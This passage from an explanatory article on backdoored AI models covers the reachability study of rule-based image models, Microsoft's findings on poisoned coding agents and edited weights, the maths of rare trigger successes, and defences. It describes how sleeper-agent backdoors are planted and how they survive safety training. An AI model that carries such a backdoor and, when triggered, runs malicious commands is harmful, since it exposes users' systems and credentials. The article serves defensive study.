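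Post-training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one.

### When the rules make a target unreachable

In September 2026, Corallo and colleagues studied whether a model that reasons would be harder to backdoor, but they tested image models, not language models that write out their reasoning. Their system, DeepProbLog, uses a neural network to recognise what is in an image and a fixed logic program of hand-written rules to work out the answer. They compared it with an ordinary network that had the same image encoder and training data.

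The comparison covered four tasks and four attacks, each in a targeted and an untargeted version. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and each result is an average over five runs. In the arithmetic tasks, the model receives an image of a handwritten digit and a second digit as a number, then adds or multiplies them. The attacker can put a trigger on the image but can't change the second digit or the rules.

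These are the success rates for the BadNets patch:

| Task and target answer | Ordinary network | With fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 9 | 99.8% | 9.8% |
| Addition, 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Multiplication, 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 59.9% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 24 | 80.7% | 10.0% |

Accuracy on clean arithmetic inputs was at least 98% for both kinds of model, so R_s hardly distinguishes them. The differences in R_b come from what Corallo and colleagues call reachability. If K(z, c) is the answer that the rules give for a recognised digit z and a supplied digit c, the reachability of a target answer t is

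max over z of the probability that K(z, c) = t

The probability is over the values of c in the test. If the trigger makes the network predict the same digit every time, attack success can't exceed this probability. To get 9 by addition, the attacker can make the network predict a 4, but the sum is 9 only when the supplied digit is 5, about one time in ten. In multiplication, predicting a 0 always gives 0. A target of 13 is impossible because no two digits multiply to 13.

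According to the paper's text, every attack on the ordinary network with target 13 in multiplication had a success rate of at least 84%, but this contradicts the 59.9% the paper reports for the patch. The 84% matches the lowest result for a working attack in the addition task. The spread between the five runs suggests that the patch worked in three and failed in two. FTrojan, one of the four attacks, failed on both kinds of model in the arithmetic tasks.

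Rules gave much less protection when they allowed many answers. In a clothing task, the rules allowed the answer "bag" with nine out of ten accompanying items, and the patch succeeded 81.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% on the ordinary network. Rules also gave only limited protection against untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer.

These results provide little evidence about whether written reasoning protects a language model, because the model generates its reasoning with the same parameters that contain the backdoor, and its final answer need not follow from that reasoning. A closer equivalent would be a fixed limit outside the model, such as a program that blocks an agent from deleting files.

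### When one success is enough

Coding agents make such limits important. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, warn that poisoned post-training data and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can let an outsider run commands on the user's computer, which is known as remote code execution.

Suppose a backdoor in a coding agent works in only 1.4% of triggered uses. Its R_b is 0.986, which would normally count as a failed attack. But if a backdoor has a success rate a on each triggered use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one success in n uses is

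1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

| Triggered uses | Chance of at least one success, a = 1.4% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 300 | 99% |

An attacker who needs to steal one password would care more about this figure than the average. Independence is a strong assumption, however. If the backdoor always works on a few prompts and never on the rest, repeating a prompt that fails won't help.

R_b also does not measure the amount of damage, as the comparison of digits and stop signs showed. Suppose one backdoor produces gibberish in 90% of 1,000 triggered uses, and each failure costs €1, for a total of €900. Another runs a malicious command in only 1.4% of 1,000 triggered uses, but the first success exposes a company's credentials and costs €100,000. The second backdoor has a much higher R_b and does over 100 times as much harm, so a defender who ranked the two by attack success rate would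 deal with the less harmful one first.

Souly and colleagues suggest filtering the data before training, then searching the trained model for backdoors and trying to elicit the unwanted behaviour. Testing only whether a coding agent's output works would miss an addition like the one in AISLE's example, so reviewers also need to look for changes unrelated to the task.

Checking the data isn't enough if the checkpoint may have been altered. Pogorelec reported on edited models, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant the backdoor. Frontier agents could identify the anomalous edits, so AI systems can help inspect models, though a trusted copy of the original parameters is still valuable for comparison. The researchers advise checking model weights as carefully as code, as reported in TechRadar's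 *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Nobody has yet seen the technique used outside research, according to Kobie (2026) in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

Limiting what an agent may do can reduce the harm from a backdoor even when every inspection misses it. In an isolated environment with no passwords and no network connection, a malicious command can still damage the files there, but it cannot steal credentials or send anything out.
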